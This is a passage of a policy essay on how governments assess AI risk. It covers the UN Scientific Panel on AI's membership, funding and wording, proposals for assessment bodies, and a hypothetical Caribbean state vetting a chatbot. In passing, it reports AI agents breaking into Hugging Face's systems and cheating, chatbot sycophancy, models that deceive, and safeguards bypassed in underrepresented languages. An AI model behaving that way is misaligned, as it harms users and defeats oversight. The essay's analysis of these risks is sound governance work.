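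An AI panel with the same procedure would face the same trade-off. Delegates might have struck out the UN Panel's figure for the American share of computing power, as delegates in Berlin did with the income groups. If American officials had instead approved the figure, they would find it harder to dismiss the Panel. Since the United States voted against the Panel's membership, deadlock would probably have been more likely than either outcome.

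### Company employees on the UN Panel

There is no vote on the UN Panel's text, so the dispute over its neutrality has centred on its members and its funding. According to Oweke, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists them as Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya; Joëlle Barral, who leads research at Google DeepMind; Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta; and Silvio Savarese, chief scientist at Salesforce. The page lists nobody who works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

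Two members from companies elsewhere bring the count to six. Román Orús co-founded the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing, and Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian state-controlled bank that builds its own AI models. Neznamov is the only Russian member. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert Russia nominated.

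These jobs are public record, but they do not show what anyone wrote or argued. Four members cannot outvote the other 36, but they may still have more influence than their number suggests, because the Panel works by broad consensus in seven small groups, where one persistent member can hold out for softer wording. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had recommended no more than three experts with industry ties in any working group, with a separate council for companies' views. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) limits only the number of members who share an employer, to two, so that rule alone would have allowed 20 companies to supply all 40 members.

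The EU bars employees of AI developers from its scientific panel. If the UN Panel had the same rule, it would have had to exclude its members from Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, and would have lost people who know how companies build and test AI systems.

Employment is a narrow measure of industry influence because companies also fund a great deal of university research. ICCL, an Irish civil liberties group, warned the European Commission in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) that AI companies had invested heavily in academia to influence regulators indirectly. Oweke's count would leave out a professor whose laboratory depends on a company grant.

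According to the Inquirer, the American representative complained of "the nontransparent way" the UN had picked the Panel's members. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's digital office had reviewed the candidates, and all three also help to staff the Panel's secretariat. Oweke writes that governments had not wanted to leave the staffing to the digital office, because UN bodies compete for mandates and donors' money, but the head of the office now coordinates it.

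Three people who helped edit and draft the July report answered to the Panel on its content and to the United Nations University only for administration, the UN explains at the end of the report. This was a sensible precaution, but the UN describes no such arrangement for the nine rapporteurs from other UN bodies.

Companies have a larger role in another UN project, the AI for Good Global Commission. Common Dreams reports that the ITU set it up in July 2026 with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, as co-chair and Amazon's chief executive as a member. The commission is separate from the Panel, but Salesforce has a senior figure on each.

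### The dispute over money

The UN Panel lists Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which draws on the fortune of eBay's founder, as its donors. Its secretariat acknowledges that without these donors the Panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities". The General Assembly told the UN to support the Panel within existing resources, so the Panel has needed outside money from the start.

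In July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the Panel had not published the amounts or conditions of the contributions it received, the split between money and help in kind, or its members' declarations of interest. The founding resolution called for voluntary contributions to be "made public in the interest of full transparency", and a list of contributors' names barely satisfies this. Tucker and colleagues added that none of these omissions was "evidence of capture".

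A more serious allegation came on 25 September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, a *Byline Times* investigation (Ahmed, 2026), reported close ties between the Panel and donors who had financed AI companies that the Panel assessed. The headline named OpenAI and Anthropic and stated that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such an acknowledgement matters because the United Nations FAQ had relied on disclosure and members' personal status to keep the advice impartial. But a person can have a conflict of interest, and so a reason for bias, without acting on it.

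The public record documents the donors' names, the four members' jobs and the fact that some details are missing. A newspaper investigation found the ties to investors. The claim that any donor or employer softened the Panel's conclusions is an inference, and proving it would take evidence such as a draft that changed after a donor objected. The report's content does not settle the question. The report includes a warning about companies testing their own models, which no developer would have asked for, but some critics think that alarming accounts of AI's power help to sell it.

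Disclosure can help readers take possible influences into account, as two notes under the article by Tucker and colleagues show. One states that Virginia Dignum, one of the five writers, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel. According to the other, Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received grants from the Omidyar Network, one of the Panel's donors, though the grants did not stop the site from publishing the criticism.

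### How wording can favour one side

An assessment can favour one side even if every fact in it is correct. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) traces how official definitions of AI changed over seven years. In 2019 the OECD described AI as a system that pursues "human-defined objectives". Its 2023 revision dropped "human-defined" and referred to "explicit or implicit objectives". The EU's AI Act kept the new phrase but described systems as "designed to operate" with some autonomy, which at least implies a designer. The UN Panel's definition describes AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither objectives nor designers.

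Salvaggio argues that this language hides the people responsible. The Panel wrote, for example, that chatbots had developed sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Salvaggio replies that companies' training methods strengthened the habit and that executives released the products anyway. Officials who read the Panel's version will look for a technical fix, whereas Salvaggio's would lead them to question the company. A ministry without its own specialists may see only the Panel's version.

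The criticism is fair about responsibility, but Salvaggio's explanation for the wording is weaker. He thinks it reflects Yoshua Bengio's concern that people will lose control of AI. But much of the sentence closely follows the OECD's 2023 text, and the OECD had removed "human-defined" before the Panel existed. There is also a technical reason to mention implicit objectives, since a model that developers reward for one thing can end up pursuing another. Elsewhere in the report, the Panel wrote that "design and deployment decisions" are the main drivers of harm, and Salvaggio wants it to build on that line.

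The argument resumed in September, when the Panel published its first thematic brief, on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the members chose a case that suited the theme of losing control and then treated it mainly as a fault in the model. They would have started with who built and deployed the system and why they had not secured it. The brief does discuss civil liability, but emphasizes how hard it is to apply to advanced AI.

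The members had tried to answer part of this criticism in advance by explaining that words such as "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour, which follows from "deliberate corporate choices". Tucker and colleagues reply that the members then ignored their own caution, for example by describing agents that "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward to benefit their group.

AISI's simulated hacking challenges suggest that both the model and the company matter. The models' attack rates differed too widely for poor test security to be the whole explanation. But companies trained all of the models, so it is possible to describe how a model behaves without excusing its developer. The Panel could have avoided much of the dispute by naming the company's decisions whenever it described what the agents did.

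Naming companies has caused trouble at another UN event. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI for good, with caveats* (2025), the researcher Abeba Birhane recounts a talk at the ITU's AI for Good summit. One of her slides opposed the use of AI for war crimes and showed the logos of Microsoft, Amazon and three other companies. She says the organisers told her to remove the slide or add hundreds of other logos so that it did not single those companies out. This is her account, and a summit talk is not a scientific assessment, but it shows how an organiser can protect companies without disputing a fact.

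### Why the best-informed assessors are the most dependent

An assessor normally needs the developer's consent to examine an unreleased model, so the developer can set conditions. OpenAI, for example, barred Transluce from publishing results about models for internal use only. Security agencies can also restrict what their testers publish, by classifying the findings. The NSA may learn more about a model's hacking ability than any scientific panel, but a foreign ministry will probably never read its report.

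The UN Panel, by contrast, can publish what it likes but cannot test a company's claims. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a security commentary from flyingpenguin, makes this complaint. It traces the Panel's claims about Mythos to two Anthropic pages and a blog post from Mozilla, a partner in Anthropic's early-access programme, and calls this a closed circle. That is a little harsh on Mozilla, which was repairing flaws in its own browser and knew whether they were real. Still, the Panel did not have to rely so heavily on the companies, because AISI had already published its own tests.

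Open-weight models largely avoid this trade-off because testers don't need anyone's permission. For closed models, a law can grant access without the company's consent, as in the EU. The assessor then depends on the Commission instead, which regulates AI companies but also wants more of them in Europe. The same difficulty remains when companies invite outside checks, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) includes the question "Who Chooses the Watchdogs?" in its full headline.

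### Which safeguards help

Requiring experts to disclose their interests is the easiest safeguard, but bodies differ widely in how they do it. Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable public database, while the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and in reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential and has a standing committee review them. UN Panel members must declare their interests when they apply and keep the information current, but outsiders cannot inspect it. Publishing the declarations would let journalists and governments check them, although members would still have the same interests.

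Recusal goes further, because a member with a conflict takes no part in the decision. It works best when the decision concerns one company. For example, a member of the EU's panel who has a contract with OpenAI could sit out a decision about an alert on an OpenAI model. Recusal is much harder to apply to a general report on AI, since almost every chapter affects Microsoft or Google. The UN Panel could at least keep company employees from leading the drafting of sections about their own employer's products.

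Funding from a mix of sources reduces any one donor's influence. Tucker and colleagues want pooled contributions, so that nobody can link a country's money to a particular result. Pooling helps less if one donor supplies a large share, as the IPCC found when the United States stopped paying. Money from the regular UN budget would be steadier, but governments, including those that dislike the Panel, would have to agree on the amount.

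A published method makes it easier to catch a biased choice of evidence. If the Panel's published method had required members to look for independent tests before citing a developer's figures, readers could have asked why AISI's results were missing. Tucker and colleagues also complain that the Panel gave frontier AI and catastrophic risk too much prominence, in line with the interests of some of its best-known members. That is debatable, since the report has only a few paragraphs on loss of control and a great deal on languages, schools and health. The dispute can't be settled without an account of how the members ranked their topics.

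Recorded dissent would show readers views that the Panel's cautious consensus leaves out. A member who thought a risk was much greater than the text suggested could say so without the others having to weaken the main finding. But a company or government could quote a lone objection as proof that the science is unsettled. The Panel could limit this by requiring dissenters to give their evidence and by stating how many members agreed with them.

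A guaranteed right to publish matters most for assessors with privileged access, because nobody else can reveal what they have seen. Short delays and narrow redactions can protect software users and trade secrets. But the right to publish is much weaker if the company can respond by refusing access to its next model, so assessors also need a right of access. The EU's AI Office can compel a developer to give it access to its models but decides for itself what to publish. None of the bodies in the table has both rights in law. METR has something close to both at Anthropic, but Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it chooses.

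## Should one body do the work, or several?

No assessor is guaranteed both access and the right to publish, so governments have to combine sources. Pouget and colleagues argued in August 2024 that no single organisation could do the whole job. Involving many governments gives a report political weight but slows it down, and relying strictly on peer-reviewed research leaves out the newest evidence.

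### Two reports at two speeds

Pouget and colleagues proposed two reports. For one, the UN would run a process like the IPCC's, in which governments and scientists would spend several years producing a broad report on AI's risks and benefits. This process would be slow and less independent, but officials who had negotiated the text would be more likely to act on it.

Independent scientists would meanwhile publish a report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year. Governments could endorse the report's questions but would not control its answers. The scientists could therefore attempt forecasts and scenarios, which government delegates would probably argue over.

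The UN could formally request the yearly report as evidence for its own report. The two bodies could also hold joint events, give each other observer status and share experts or staff. But Pouget and colleagues warned that tying the yearly report's publication to the UN process could delay it, and they warned against pressure to make the two reports agree. They cited the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change for the British government, to show that a good outside report can influence the UN without a formal link.

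### Who should host the yearly report

The yearly report would need a permanent host. Pouget and colleagues set four criteria: competence (money, contacts, expertise and experience), independence from any one government or company, robustness (disputes among members or funders do not distort the work) and global inclusiveness. They rated three candidates but stressed that the ratings were only a first indication. One candidate was the International Science Council (ISC), a non-governmental umbrella group for scientific organisations.

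| Criterion | Network of institutes | OECD | ISC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Uncertain | Strong | Uncertain |
| Independence | Mixed | Mixed | Strong |
| Robustness | Strong | Mixed | Mixed |
| Global inclusiveness | Weak | Mixed | Strong |

The Network's rating for robustness now looks too generous. Pouget and colleagues thought a small group of friendly countries doing technical work would avoid dramatic disagreements. The United States has since stayed out of two of the three joint tests, and the White House has reportedly told the American centre to stop publishing reports on models. The other members carried on, so "mixed" seems about right for robustness. The "weak" rating for inclusiveness is still accurate, because neither China nor India has joined.

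The OECD earned its "strong" rating for competence partly through yearly expert reports such as its *Economic Outlook*. That experience has not been enough to keep its AI capability ratings up to date. In June 2026 they were 19 months old, and the OECD had missed its own target for updating them.

The ISC's ratings have not been tested, because others ran both full editions of the Safety Report. The ISC usually raises money project by project, so its independence would depend on its donors, as the dispute over the UN Panel's funding suggests. Good science may also have little effect on policy. The ISC's Antarctic committee, for example, has produced robust findings on climate change, but governments have been negotiating over marine protected areas in the Southern Ocean since 2002.

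The British government agreed to provide the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report* until countries settled on a long-term international home, according to the 2025 edition (Bengio, 2025). Britain's AISI was still running the secretariat, together with Mila, for the February 2026 edition. The summits could not easily take over. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) points out that they have hosts through 2028 but still rely on an ad hoc secretariat.

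### What the UN chose instead

The UN followed only part of this advice. Its Panel covers a broad range of subjects, as Pouget and colleagues wanted, but it publishes every year and governments do not approve the text. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a UN report led only by scientists could dilute the material on risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

The warning about dilution was only partly right. The Panel's July report had just a few paragraphs on loss of control, but in September its members devoted their first thematic brief to the subject. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the brief on 21 September, weeks after the summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The members released an "advance unedited version" to reach world leaders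 gathering in New York. Governments could hardly have negotiated a summary that quickly.

Legitimacy is harder to judge. In April the South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, called the Panel "well-positioned" to provide rigorous and independent insights. Developing countries had argued unsuccessfully for a formal link between the Panel and governments. The South Centre's support suggests that a broad membership can earn goodwill without such a link, although goodwill does not commit governments to the findings.

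As a result, there are two fast, independent syntheses and no slow one that governments have negotiated. A negotiated summary on AI might never have appeared, given American opposition and the deadlock over the IPCC's timetable. Pouget and colleagues had conceded that copying the IPCC might be too ambitious.

The General Assembly has a less demanding way to give a scientific report some political weight, which is to pass a resolution acknowledging it. It already does this for UNSCEAR's reports on radiation, and could do the same for the UN Panel's. A recorded vote would show which governments accepted the findings, without letting any of them change the text.

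### A consortium of testers

Syntheses depend on test results, and nobody coordinates the testing worldwide. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a body that would include AI developers and outside evaluators. The body would set priorities, delegate evaluations, accredit evaluators, produce standards and help coordinate the response when a test revealed a serious risk.

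One paper listed six outside evaluators known to be working on large-scale risks in September 2023. Most studied extreme dangers, such as models that copy themselves or deceive people, and neglected wider harm to economies and political systems. A consortium could direct some effort towards those harms.

A consortium could also simplify cooperation. If six developers, six evaluators and ten state institutes each dealt with every organisation in the other two groups, they would need 156 separate relationships (6 × 6 + 6 × 10 + 6 × 10), compared with 22 if each dealt only with the consortium.

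The idea looks more useful now than in 2023. OpenAI's arrangements with four evaluators for its November 2026 pilot gave them different access and publishing rights. Evaluators who compete for access have a reason to accept weak terms, and a developer that picks its own evaluators can avoid the strictest. A consortium could set the same conditions for everyone.

The main weakness is that companies would belong to the body that tests them. If one left in protest, it could withdraw access to its models. Gruetzemacher and colleagues were wary of industry's influence in other ways, and rejected the idea that developers should do most capability testing themselves. Their consortium would be more trustworthy if developers supplied money and access but had no vote on which tests to run or what to publish.

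### Combining national assessments

Tests of frontier models reveal little about how AI affects a particular country. In *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, published in The Global Observatory, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the United Nations University describes four ways to assess risk.

| Who collects the data | Who analyses them | Precedent | Main drawback |
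|---|---|---|---|
| UN | UN, for the whole world | IPCC | Can miss local conditions |
| UN | UN, country by country | Monitoring of food insecurity | Expensive and hard to coordinate |
| Each country | Each country, then the UN combines the results | World Health Organization's monitoring of epidemic risks | Uneven quality and late reports |
| UN | Each country | World Bank's climate data portal | May include no assessment of risk |

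Fournier-Tombs expected the UN Panel to start with a global assessment, as it did, and suggested adding national ones over time. Countries could report to the Panel in a common format, or an observatory at the OECD or UNESCO could assess them. If the national assessments used the same measures every year, governments could see whether risks fell after a country passed a law, which a general review of published research can rarely show.

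Many countries have nobody to carry out an assessment. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, says high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to incidents such as cybersecurity breaches, while low-income countries have six (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). A world total compiled from national reports would have its biggest gaps where countries are least prepared.

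Those gaps would not mean the risk was low. Fournier-Tombs reasons that a country with little AI adoption faces little AI risk, but Gill notes that "the risk can travel anywhere". A criminal abroad can use AI to attack a bank in a country that hardly uses the technology.

Regional assessments may be more realistic. Pouget and colleagues suggested regional institutes where governments could pool resources. On 23 November 2026, participants at a UN summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, proposed regional pools of the chips that run AI models, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks.

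allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the proposed framework would include common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. These could give national reports the shared format they need. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so others will have to persuade governments to negotiate the framework.

### The case against a central assessor

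The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), an American free-market think tank, opposes creating any IPCC for AI. CEI's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, written soon after the Bletchley summit, repeats several criticisms of the IPCC: its reports are too pessimistic, scientists feel pressure to conform, and governments can fill author teams with people who share their views. CEI does not want a panel on AI to have the same problems, and warns that companies could end up needing the panel's approval to release frontier models.

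That last fear has not come true. Neither the UN Panel nor the Safety Report's writers can block a model, and testing remains voluntary in Britain and under the American executive order. In the EU, the power to take a model off the market belongs to the Commission, not the scientific panel. CEI's concern is partly justified there, because an alert from the panel can lead officials to investigate a model.

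Pouget and colleagues report that Ireland's representative objected to the "excessively negative" tone of the interim Safety Report. They also mention the opposite complaint about the IPCC, that it made overly optimistic predictions about climate impacts for the sake of political compromise.

Groupthink is the more serious problem, because so many of the expert bodies include Yoshua Bengio. Moving the work elsewhere might not solve it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, take on the assessments and learn from the IPCC's process. Governments would have less say over the assessments' authors, but researchers could still feel pressure to agree, and many work for AI companies.

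The best reply to CEI is that governments would still need assessments and would get more of them from interested parties. UNRIC's *AI explained*, a UN summary, notes that developers already carry out many safety assessments of their own technology. Without a public synthesis, a ministry would find it harder to tell whether a company's claims were unusual or widely accepted.

A central assessor also doesn't need a monopoly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants in an expert workshop liked the IPCC's approach, in which one body synthesises the results of many independently developed models. If one team makes a mistake, its results may stand out from the others. The participants recognised that this would be harder for AI, because developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down risks. But groupthink does less damage if the underlying results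 are public and anyone can publish a rival summary.

### The costs of many bodies and of one

Several bodies take up more of officials' time than one. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes roughly six weeks in which the G7 met AI executives in Évian, the UN held its Global Dialogue and the International Telecommunication Union ran two more events. China was also preparing its own conference. A large foreign ministry can send different people to each meeting, but a small one has to choose which to attend.

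Adding more forums can also give more influence to governments that already have plenty. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of a UN advisory body, examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Only seven countries took part in all of them, while most countries took part in none.

Agreement between bodies may be weaker evidence if their errors are linked. Suppose two assessors each have a one-in-five chance of missing a serious fault. If their errors are independent, both will miss it one time in 25. If they rely on the same misleading figures from a developer, both could miss it one time in five. The UN Panel and the Safety Report overlap, so their agreement on frontier AI is weaker evidence than agreement between independent bodies would be.

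When assessors disagree, governments can pick the answer they like. For example, a minister who wanted to play down the gap between Chinese and American models could quote DeepSeek's figure of two months and ignore the American centre's figure of eight.

A single assessor would give a single number, but that number would be no less uncertain, and fewer people would notice if it were wrong. Salvaggio worries that governments around the world will overlook human responsibility in their policies because the UN Panel does. The OECD and the EU have their own definitions of AI, which officials can at least compare with the Panel's.

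Relying on one body also risks leaving governments without assessments if it fails. When the American centre came under political pressure, AISI kept publishing tests. The UN Panel has no comparable substitute for much of its work. Oweke writes that if the Panel "fails to command authority", no other institution combines its scope, representation and gravitas.

Relying on one body is riskier than having several duplicate each other's work, because duplication mostly wastes time and money, while an unchallenged error can mislead every government at once. Several teams should therefore test models and collect evidence. But governments with few specialists also need one regular publication that compares the results and explains why they differ. The UN Panel could include this comparison in its annual report.

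### How a small state might decide

An imaginary Caribbean state has 300,000 people, no testing institute and two officials who work on AI. Its welfare ministry wants to use a chatbot, built on a new American model, to answer questions about benefits and clinics. Many citizens speak a creole at home.

The officials start with the UN Panel's November 2026 brief on building AI capacity, which might save them from buying the wrong thing. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the brief advises countries to start from the problem they need to solve, and says they can use existing systems, adapt open models or build their own. A simpler tool that finds official answers might be enough. The brief also warns that models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* adds that people can get past safety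 protections more easily in some of these languages.

If the ministry still wants the chatbot, the officials can use the Safety Report to list what might go wrong and which safeguards to ask about. They can then look for test results on this model from AISI and other institutes, though they may find a hacking score and nothing on safeguards. AISI's experts got past the protections of every system they tested in their first two years, so the officials should assume that someone will get past this chatbot's protections too, and not give it access to citizens' records. If the ministry later wants the model to file forms on its own, Gray Swan's scores may show how often it cheats as an agent.

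California's law requires the developer to publish its safety framework and a report on the new model, though both are the company's own account. The officials search the OECD's incident monitor for problems with similar chatbots, knowing that an empty result proves little. They ask the supplier for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and its answers to the G7 questionnaire. These help them check how the supplier manages risk, but not whether the chatbot gives correct answers.

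They still don't know how well it works in the local creole. The UN Panel advises governments to test models in local languages and dialects before using them in public services (Boechat 2026, *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*). Even among the OECD's richer countries, only 39% require a risk assessment before deployment, though 83% have bodies responsible for governing public-sector AI, according to OECD figures Boechat cites.

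The officials therefore run their own test, using the Network's guidance. Native speakers write 300 realistic questions and grade the answers themselves, because AI graders were often too lenient in the Network's multilingual tests. Suppose none of the answers is badly wrong. If the true rate of serious errors were 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 answers would be about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). The officials can then be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, provided that citizens ask similar questions.

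If citizens ask 20,000 questions a month, an error rate just below 1% would still produce almost 200 bad answers. That is too many for advice about medicines or decisions about who gets a benefit. It may be acceptable for questions about clinic hours, where a mistake usually means a wasted trip.

The government permits the chatbot for six months and only for simple questions, with a clerk available to handle the rest. The contract requires the supplier to announce every change to the model, so the officials can repeat the test. It also lets the government shut the service down at once. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued at the Bridgetown summit that such a right "has to be a condition of the sale".

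If the sources conflict, the officials should rely on the evidence that bears most directly on the decision. A developer's high safety scores in English do not outweigh bad advice in the creole test. But if AISI later reports that attackers can hijack the model, the officials should suspend the chatbot even if it did well in the local test, because 300 ordinary questions would not have revealed that weakness.

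This work could take two officials several weeks. Neighbouring governments could share the reading and the tests of the model's security, and those whose citizens speak related creoles could adapt the same questions. Each government would still have to decide which mistakes would be tolerable in its own public services.
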